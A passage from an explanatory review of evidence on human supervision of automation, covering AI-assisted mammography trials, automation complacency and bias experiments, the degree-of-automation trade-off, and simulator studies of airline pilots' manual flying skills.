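| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44.3%, according to an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women cited in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. That alone would reduce the average number of readings per mammogram from 2 to about 1.1, or by 45%.

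MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the AI method was worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, and the AI method passed because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was below 1.2.

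The result makes it unlikely that the AI method increases interval cancers by more than 18%. It doesn't show that the method reduces them, because the confidence interval also includes no change and a small increase. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the trial as achieving a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The same data would have failed the test if the margin had been 15%. Accepting some risk of a worse result makes sense here because the method saves so much of radiologists' time, but how much risk to accept is a value judgement.

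The gain in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, is statistically significant (p = 0.031). With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The gain therefore comes mostly from the 80 or so extra cancers found at screening, since the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

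Finding those extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and diagnosing those leads only to unnecessary treatment. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Several more years of results would show how many of the extra cancers were simply found early.

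The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from that of marking suspicious areas. It also doesn't show how the AI would perform without radiologists, since at least one read every mammogram. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial used one AI system, Transpara 1.7.0, and mammography machines from one manufacturer. Results could differ with another system or in a clinic where one radiologist normally reads each scan.

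### How the work was divided

The division of work between the algorithm and the professional explains much of the difference between these trials. In the X-ray experiment, the AI and the radiologist answered the same question from the same image. The radiologist then had to work out how much the AI's answer added, a hard statistical problem that most people would get wrong. Doctors with GPT-4 faced a similar problem when its diagnosis differed from their own.

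In the mammography trial, the AI's score determined how many people read each scan, so much of the benefit did not depend on anyone weighing the score correctly. In the Colorado trial, the score summarised the family's past, while the team assessed the new allegation. The teams knew what the score left out. It predicted foster care placement and they were deciding whether to investigate, so they didn't have to choose between the score and their own judgement.

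Dane County fits this explanation less well. The score there also summarised a person's past, and the judge heard things at the hearing that the score did not include, yet the advice did not help. One possible reason is that a judge can take in nine facts about a criminal record fairly quickly, while a family's contact with child protection may be scattered across years of files, which makes a summary more useful. The Colorado teams also discussed each case together, which may have helped them use the score sensibly.

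The trials differ in so many other ways that the division of work can't be the whole explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI flags something in an image or during a procedure. AI may be better suited to these tasks than to open-ended diagnosis. A hospital could separate the two explanations by using one AI system in both roles, randomly assigning it to either advise the radiologist on a scan or decide who reads it.

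## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

The judges, doctors and social workers in these trials made the decisions, with advice from a machine. In a chemical plant or an airliner, the automation often does the task while a person watches in case it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people may be badly suited to this monitoring.

A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, which requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may handle the controls like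 a novice.

The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so the process probably needs unusual actions. Someone out of practice can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They may also know little about what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who steps in suddenly doesn't get that preparation. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work under manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

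Monitoring automation is also difficult. Companies install computers to make decisions faster than people can and to take more variables into account, so operators can't check each decision as the computer makes it. An alarm can draw attention to a fault, but someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to log readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until further compensation is impossible.

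Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and some of her examples involve problems other than overreliance on automation. At one plant, the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. In a study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Laboratory experiments can test her claims about attention and sudden takeovers, but they are too short to show how years without practice affect a skill.

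### Watching for rare events

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals over a long period. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice as far as usual, and they had to report it. People missed more of the double jumps as the watch went on. (Drivers who supervise partly automated cars in simulators show a similar decline.)

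Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work and similar studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Her claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" is too strong, since people whose detection rate is falling still catch some signals. But if a plant has only about one fault a month and depends on someone noticing it, there is good reason to install an alarm.

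Mackworth's volunteers had only the clock to watch, while pilots and plant operators usually have several things to do at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested people who were doing several tasks. Forty participants worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

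For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted this as complacency. A low detection rate alone wouldn't prove that, because someone with three tasks should spend less time on the one the machine does well, and it may be reasonable to miss a few failures in order to fly properly. The comparison between the groups is more convincing, because people watched the changing routine more closely even though it was about as reliable overall as the two constant ones taken together. Reliability doesn't easily explain that difference. People seem to have stopped paying attention once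 a routine's behaviour became predictable.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very well, however reliable the automated routine was. The lapses therefore came from dividing attention between tasks. This is consistent with Mackworth's finding that people with nothing else to do can get worse during a long watch, because a 30-minute session may end before that decline has much effect. People who are busy with other tasks may neglect the automation much sooner.

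### Following a wrong recommendation

Parasuraman's participants had to notice what the automation missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, also studied what people do when a computer recommends the wrong action. Some participants did a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions, and others did it without one. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, so participants who relied on it could make an error of omission when it failed to alert them, or an error of commission when its recommendation was wrong.

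Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, some with a computer aid and some with only their instruments. The students with the aid performed worse, with a much lower response rate. They could have read the same instruments, so they had no less information. But students in a simple simulator have little training and little at stake, and working pilots might check their instruments more carefully.

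Even trained and experienced radiologists can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25% and the most experienced about 46%.

Experience seems to have protected these radiologists somewhat, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right. It may not protect people in every field. In a study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier, one of Skitka's co-authors, the experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Perhaps experience makes people better at recognising a bad suggestion, but also gives them more time to get used to automation that nearly always works.

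Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment seemed to show the opposite problem, because radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Both results can be true, because Dratsch's figures cover only the cases in which the suggestion was wrong, and anyone who uses advice at all will sometimes be misled when it is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist reads 70 of 100 scans correctly without help, and an AI reads 90 correctly. If the radiologist always follows the AI, they get 90 right, 20 more than before. But they misread all ten scans that the AI gets wrong, when they might have read five of those correctly without it. A study of only those ten scans would make the AI look very harmful. It would accurately measure the harm from each wrong suggestion, but the AI's overall effect also depends on how often its suggestions are wrong and how much the correct ones help.

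A low score after wrong advice also doesn't always show automation bias, because people may have had no other evidence that the advice was wrong. An instrument that contradicts a flight computer gives a clear warning, but a mammogram may be so ambiguous that a careful reader could reasonably accept the wrong suggestion.

### More automation and worse recovery

These experiments mostly compared people with and without an aid, or varied how reliable the aid was. A designer also has to choose the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does without a person. Researchers often divide a task into four stages, from gathering information to acting. In a hospital, for example, a machine could draw attention to an abnormal symptom, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The degree of automation rises when the machine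 handles later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the result as a trade-off in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but made performance worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

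The experiments measured very different things, from the time taken to find a fault to errors in keeping a process on target, and few reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, treating statistically insignificant differences in performance as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with better performance, −1 if it always goes with worse performance, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. With three systems, if the most automated beats the other two and those two tie, tau is about 0.82.

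| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the trade-off, although the workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The individual experiments were less consistent. Performance after a breakdown was worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that tested it, essentially unrelated to automation in three and better in one. Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next, fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, rose in two and did not change in four.

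Ranks also don't show how large the losses were. An operator who takes two seconds longer to recover and one who destroys the equipment could produce the same tau, provided both differences were significant. A designer needs to know the size of the loss to decide whether the benefits in routine operation outweigh it.

The researchers found a stronger trade-off in the six experiments comparing machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose or recommended an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people keep a better grasp of a situation when they have to choose the action themselves. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general design rule.

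### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to professionals doing complex work. In their commentary, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. It had just 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

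For their own test of the trade-off, the two researchers reanalysed data from a 2002 experiment that had not been designed to test it. In a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, eight licensed crews of three worked through procedures with four degrees of automation, from fully manual to highly automated. In each scenario the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. Later disturbances brought the same valve back into use, and the crew had to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

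Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that more automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness improved, whereas the trade-off predicts a decline. One possible reason for the improvement is that automating the procedure left the crews more time to watch the rest of the plant.

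Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the experiment varied the automation of the procedures, but the fault was in a valve, so it didn't test what happens when the automation itself gives a wrong instruction or disappears. A system that helps people manage faults should not make them worse at it while the system keeps working.

The objection is partly right, because the stuck valve prevented the automated procedure from moving to its next step and the crews had to deal with automation that could no longer do its job. But unlike the faulty aids given to Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists, the system never misled the crews, so the experiment provides little evidence about automation bias.

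The second objection concerns the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, so the questionnaire may have measured general knowledge of the plant instead of awareness of its current state. It did avoid interrupting the crew's work by stopping the simulation to question them, and Jamieson and Skraaning argue that operators had to keep track of the valve throughout the scenario.

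Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off. The operators' own ratings did fit the prediction, because they reported more difficulty keeping up with the process as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that operators might have given such ratings simply because the automation was new to them. That is possible, but unfamiliarity might also affect how they would handle a real failure.

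The last objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and defended their original conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). This makes a large loss less likely in that kind of task, but it doesn't address the objection about what failed.

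Two other studies provide less direct evidence. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming performance after a failure. The statistics imply about a dozen participants at most, and most seem to have been engineers. They worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures. In the other study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators supported it. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

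The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions about simple work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the trade-off applies to complex work in real settings. The evidence for the trade-off is reasonably good among students doing laboratory tasks. The best experiment on trained crews found no such loss after an equipment fault, but a test in which the automation gives crews wrong information would be more relevant to many accidents.

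Such a test would also need realistic failures. In many experiments the automation suddenly stops, or makes mistakes at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. Professionals may learn that a system is less reliable in certain weather or at certain stages of a procedure, and watch it more closely then, which would make them better monitors than the experiments suggest. But failures in real automation can also be harder to notice, for example when it switches to an unexpected mode or compensates for a broken part, as Bainbridge described.

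### Counting the misses that remain

Even if automation makes people worse monitors, the person and the machine together may still miss fewer events than the person did alone. If the machine misses a share m of events and the monitor catches a share c of those, the share that both miss is

m × (1 − c).

Suppose a person working alone misses 1,000 out of 10,000 events, and a machine misses 100. An attentive person monitoring the machine catches half of the events it misses, so 50 go undetected. After months with few failures to find, the monitor catches only 20%, so 80 go undetected. That is 60% more than before, but still less than a tenth of what the person missed alone. Even if the monitor stopped looking altogether, only 100 events would go undetected.

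Upgrading a machine can have the same effect. Suppose the old machine missed 4% of events and the monitor caught half of those, leaving 2% of all events undetected. The new machine misses 1%, and the monitor catches only 20% of those, leaving 0.8% undetected. Fewer events go undetected because the machine misses a quarter as many, even though the monitor now overlooks 80% of the machine's misses instead of 50%.

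Researchers would count this result as a harm if they measured only the monitor's catch rate, and as a success if they measured only total misses. In the second case, they would overlook the 30 events in 10,000 that a more attentive monitor would have caught. A hospital or airline needs the total misses to decide whether to use the machine, and the catch rate to estimate how much it could gain by keeping people attentive.

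The monitor's catch rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the difficulty of the events the machine misses. In the example, the person alone catches 90% of all events, but the attentive monitor catches only 50% of the ones the machine misses. The machine may miss mostly difficult events, which the person would often have missed too, so the lower rate needn't mean that the monitor has become complacent. To separate difficulty from inattention, researchers would have to show the same events to people working without the machine.

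The misses that remain may also be more harmful than average. In the example, if each of the 80 remaining misses is ten times as bad as a typical one, together they do as much harm as 800 typical misses, which is still less than the 1,000 for the person alone. The machine does worse if they are more than 12.5 times as bad. A full comparison would also count false alarms, which could make a machine with very few misses too disruptive to use.

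The calculation changes again if the machine sometimes stops working and the person has to do the whole task. Suppose this happens for 100 of the 10,000 events. With the inattentive monitor, about 79 of the other 9,900 events go undetected. If the person still misses 10% when working alone, the outage adds 10 more, making 89. If lack of practice has raised that rate to 30%, the outage adds 30, making 109. This is still far below 1,000, but the low average would matter little if the outage happened in an aircraft and the pilot had lost the skill of flying by hand.

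## Simulator tests of airline pilots' skills

Whether pilots have lost the skill of flying by hand depends partly on what counts as flying by hand, because the crew can switch off some of an airliner's automation and leave the rest on.

### What cockpit automation does

The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. The flight director calculates how the aircraft should pitch and bank to stay on the chosen path and displays this as a cue on the pilot's main screen. Either the autopilot or the pilot can follow the cue. The flight management computer stores the whole route. Pilots enter the waypoints, altitudes and speeds beforehand, and the computer tracks the aircraft's position, starts each new leg and shows progress on a map. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments and warns the crew about failures.

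Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, defines manual flying skills, at the most basic level, as those that automation displaces, so the pilot needs more of them as the crew switches off more systems.

| Systems in use | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| All of them | Programs the route and monitors the flight |
| Flight director, autothrottle and flight management computer | Moves the controls to follow the flight director's cue |
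| Flight management computer only | Reads the basic instruments, and decides and makes every control and thrust change |
| None | Also works out the aircraft's position and the next step, using charts and radio beacons |

Pilots say they are flying on raw data when they fly without the flight director's cue. Ebbatson describes an Airbus crew who flew an approach to East Midlands airport by hand with the flight director on. They had not selected its approach mode, so it gave no cue to descend, and the aircraft was soon slightly too high. They then switched the flight director off and continued on raw data, but the pilot could not hold a steady path or speed, and the tail hit the runway on landing.

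Reading the instruments in a regular scan and moving the controls are hand-eye skills. Tracking position without a map, choosing the next step and recognising a failed instrument are cognitive skills, which require a pilot to stop and think. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner compares the hand-eye skills to riding a bike, because people who learn them well tend to keep them.

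### A test in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both kinds of skill in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, most of them in automated aircraft. All had trained to fly on raw data at the start of their careers, but only two still practised doing so even sometimes. None practised navigating by radio beacon.

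Each pilot spent about five hours in a full simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A working 747 pilot sat beside them as copilot and did whatever they asked but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

To test hand-eye skills, the researchers left the route in the flight management computer and varied the other automation. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. The table gives the share of assignments with an error. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

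| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Approach: alignment with runway | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
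| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

Only the difference in speed errors during the missed approach was statistically significant. (The figures above come from the paper's table, but its text attributes the higher rate to flying with the flight director.) Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but mostly intact.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four pilots failed to start a descent they had just read aloud from the chart, and the resulting altitude errors averaged almost 4,700 feet. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the lowest permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors. However, four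 of the seven pilots who misjudged the point for abandoning the landing had already set the wrong course for the final approach, so a single slip could count as two errors.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. In two failures, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong while other instruments of the same type in the cockpit still worked. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong, the kind of failure that preceded the crash of Air France 447 in 2009.

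| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed the failures but often didn't investigate them properly. All five who didn't check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots whose airlines gave them some practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar failures.

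### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something unrelated. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time. The share fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and to 7% when they flew by hand on raw data.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), but found no such relationship for errors in hand flying. They suggest that pilots lose their cognitive skills when they think about other things instead of following along while the computer navigates.

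The correlations could also have a simpler explanation, since pilots who are easily distracted may make more mistakes during the test, however well they have retained the skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The experiment also lacks a baseline. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so they can't show that anyone used to navigate better or that automation caused the errors. A pilot who had spent a career in older aircraft might also have struggled with a false altimeter and a copilot who would not help. The contrast between the two kinds of skill also depends on the tasks. On raw data, pilots made speed errors in 38% of their missed-approach assignments, and without the computer, 38% of pilots flew the wrong missed-approach heading. Those two figures alone don't suggest that hand-eye skills last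 better.

### Recent practice and long-haul flying

Other researchers have compared pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who rarely do. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline in a simulator, where they flew a crosswind approach followed by a missed approach. An examiner rated the handling skills of 78% of the pilots as desirable and those of the other 22% as weaker but tolerable. The recorded data support these ratings, since the weaker group's alignment with the runway varied more than twice as much.

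Pilots' performance was related to how much they had recently flown by hand, particularly for controlling speed, but not to their total flying hours. Casner's pilots also had the most trouble with speed when they flew a missed approach on raw data.

Ebbatson's result could partly reflect pilots' own choices, because those who fly well may be more willing to switch off the autopilot. This is less of a problem when comparing fleets, because the schedule largely determines how much practice each pilot gets. A short-haul pilot may land several times in a day, while a long-haul pilot spends the same hours cruising on autopilot.

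In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline in 2014. The captains had flown over four times as many hours, but had made only 3.4 landings in the previous month, against 16.6 for the first officers. The airline chose nearly all the pilots at random and scheduled the test as part of their work. This avoids relying on volunteers, who may be more confident in their flying than other pilots.

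The test took place at night, at the end of a simulated flight to Munich. After a missed approach, the autopilot and flight director stopped working and the pilots had to land using raw data. The runway's instrument landing system sends out radio beams that show whether an aircraft is left or right of the centreline and above or below the descent path. Licensing rules allow pilots to stray from each by up to one dot on the cockpit scale.

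Seven of the 27 captains (26%) exceeded a limit, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The average size of the deviations is much stronger evidence of a difference between the groups. The captains' tracking error was more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically. Group membership correlated at over 0.7 with each, a very large effect, although comparing two extreme groups makes the correlation higher than it would be across all pilots.

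The groups differed in ways other than practice. The captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers, had left flight school 20 years earlier, and flew an aircraft over four times as heavy. The captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had practised flying by hand. So the first officers may have done better partly because of their recent simulator training.

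*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, separated some of these explanations by testing 126 randomly selected pilots on a raw-data approach. They were divided about equally among long-haul captains, long-haul first officers, short-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. If age or rank had explained the earlier result, captains should have done worse than first officers in both fleets. Recent practice also predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. The researchers concluded that hand-flying skill erodes on long-haul fleets through lack of practice.

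This is the best evidence that hand control weakens without practice. But it compares different pilots at one point in time, and long-haul pilots also fly different aircraft. *Stirring the Pot*, a related study of pilots in the same four categories, found that the link between recent practice and fine control was clearest in long-haul fleets. It also found that pilots who mostly moved the control stick along one axis at a time stayed closer to the ideal path.

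### Manoeuvres without automated guidance

*Diminishing Skills?* (AeroSafety World, 2010) describes a broader test by Michael Gillen, an airline captain. Thirty American airline pilots flew five manoeuvres without a briefing. They had no autothrottle, flight director, flight management computer or map. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence and 3 was the basic level for instrument flying.

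| Manoeuvre | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Take-off | 3.2 |
| Missed approach | 3.1 |
| Engine failure during take-off | 3.0 |
| Instrument approach | 3.0 |
| Holding | 2.4 |

Every average grade was below the licence standard, although all the pilots had said beforehand that they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. The worst grades were for holding, in which an aircraft flies a racetrack pattern around a fixed point while it waits for clearance. Without a map, the pilot has to work out how to enter the pattern and keep track of position, wind and time, so holding tests cognitive skills at least as much as hand control.

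The low grades don't mean passengers were in danger. Gillen (2008), in *Degradation of Piloting Skills*, explains that the test covered only a small part of a pilot's work and that professional pilots' overall skills remained "both safe and highly competent". Airline pilots very rarely have to fly without any of these aids. Gillen had no grades from earlier in the pilots' careers, so the size of any decline is unknown.

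Gillen found no significant difference between the 12 pilots of widebody aircraft, which mostly fly long routes, and the 18 pilots of smaller ones. Haslbeck's studies suggest there should have been one. But Gillen's groups were small, and a five-point grade can miss differences that a simulator's recordings would show.

### Whether the studies conflict

Casner found pilots' hand control mostly intact and Haslbeck found that it erodes, but their figures are closer than these conclusions suggest. On raw-data approaches, at most three of Casner's 16 pilots (19%) went off the scale in either direction. Among Haslbeck's long-haul captains, 26% exceeded one dot, about half the scale. A pilot who drifted one and a half dots from the path would therefore have failed Haslbeck's test but passed Casner's.

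The two teams also made different comparisons. Casner and colleagues found that experienced pilots could mostly still do the job by hand, while Haslbeck's team compared pilots with different amounts of practice and found that those with less flew less accurately. These findings are compatible because a pilot can lose a good deal of precision and still land safely.

Casner and colleagues looked for a relationship between hand-flying skill and recent practice and found none. But only two of their pilots ever practised on raw data, so the experiment could hardly have detected a relationship, and its result is no reason to doubt the fleet comparisons.

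There is less evidence on cognitive skills. Haslbeck's landing approach mainly tested fine control, because the radio beams showed pilots where they were. Results from Casner's navigation test and Gillen's holding pattern suggest that pilots struggle when they have to keep track of the flight themselves, but neither study compared pilots who practised this with pilots who didn't.

### How quickly people forget

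Casner and colleagues based their predictions on an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in 1971. Its subjects were 26 undergraduates, according to a detailed summary of the original report in Gardlin and Sitterley's *Degradation of Learned Skills* (1972), but Casner and colleagues describe them as pilots who stopped flying for four months. The students had four hours of classes and then either five or ten 50-minute sessions in a simple flight trainer. They returned about four months later.

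After the gap, the students made more mistakes in procedures, such as checklists and emergency drills. The increase was 20% of all possible errors for students with five training sessions and 17% for those with ten. The students' control of altitude, speed, bank and heading declined less, and they recovered their old level within two to four sessions. Students with more training lost about as much skill as the others, but started from a higher level and so still performed better after the gap.

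This fits Casner's distinction between hand-eye and cognitive skills. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to fade too, and the experiment suggests that they do, but less. Gardlin and Sitterley, however, doubt that there are two kinds of skill and think the difference comes largely from how a task is organised. A pilot holding a heading sees every error on an instrument and can correct it, whereas a forgotten checklist item may leave no sign. If they are right, a well-designed display could protect a cognitive skill, and hand control could suffer when instruments respond slowly.

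*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), the most recent large review, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. For each month without use, accuracy fell by a further 0.08 of a standard deviation and speed by 0.06. After about 6.5 months, people had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months they had lost half of the speed.

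These rates do not apply directly to airline pilots, because the review concerns skills that people stopped using. Even a long-haul pilot lands a few times a month and regularly trains in a simulator. Tatel and Ackerman found that occasional chances to perform a skill may change how fast it fades. Navigating by radio beacon is closer to the skills in the review, because none of Casner's pilots practised it.

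Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses an exponential forgetting curve to decide how often pilots should train. The calculation assumes that cognitive flying skills fall by 30% in four months, which would take a pilot below the paper's 80% threshold in about two and a half months. Leonidov attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each pilot only once, so they could not have measured a rate of decline. The assumption may mistakenly combine two other figures, the roughly 30% of variation in navigation errors that wandering thoughts accounted for in Casner's study and the four-month gap in the 1971 study.

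### Pilots returning after a break

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), which the American regulator funded, examined time away from flying. It tested 24 Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had been away for six to 12 months, and eight for one to two years.

In pilots who had stopped flying, knowledge of how the autopilot and flight management system work seemed to fade more than knowledge of engines and basic flight controls. Their ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates seemed to suffer more than their planning or communication. Pilots who stop flying therefore also get worse at using the automation, so it is hard to apply the findings to working pilots, who use it every day and lack practice only in flying without it.

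Half of the 24 pilots had trouble entering a holding pattern into the flight management system or checking it, and those who had been away did no worse than current pilots. Pilots also did worst at holding in Gillen's test, where they had no computer to help. The simplest explanation may be that airline pilots seldom have to hold, so they get little practice at it with or without automation.

### From the simulator to real flights

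Pilots in a simulator know that someone is watching them and probably expect something to go wrong. They might be much less alert when a failure comes after hours of quiet cruising. In Casner's experiment, the regular questions about their thoughts may also have helped them concentrate on the flight. But a real copilot would have pointed out many of the errors. These differences work in opposite directions, and we can't tell which matters more.

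Errors in a simulator also differ in how dangerous they would be in flight. Casner's pilots who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and abandoned the landing, which is the safe response. Setting off a stall warning 13 times is much more worrying. None of these studies followed pilots afterwards to see whether those with poor scores had more accidents, and accidents are so rare that following 126 pilots would almost certainly not reveal a difference.

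Airlines could instead look for small errors in the data that aircraft record on every flight. Ebbatson built a formula from four recorded measures of how steadily pilots flew and moved the controls. Its ratings matched the examiner's about 90% of the time, but rating every pilot "desirable" would have matched about three quarters of the time. Ebbatson also checked the formula only on the pilots whose data were used to build it. The method would need flights with enough hand flying to measure, and long-haul pilots, who most need checking, have the fewest of these.

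## Accident investigations, incident reports and surveys

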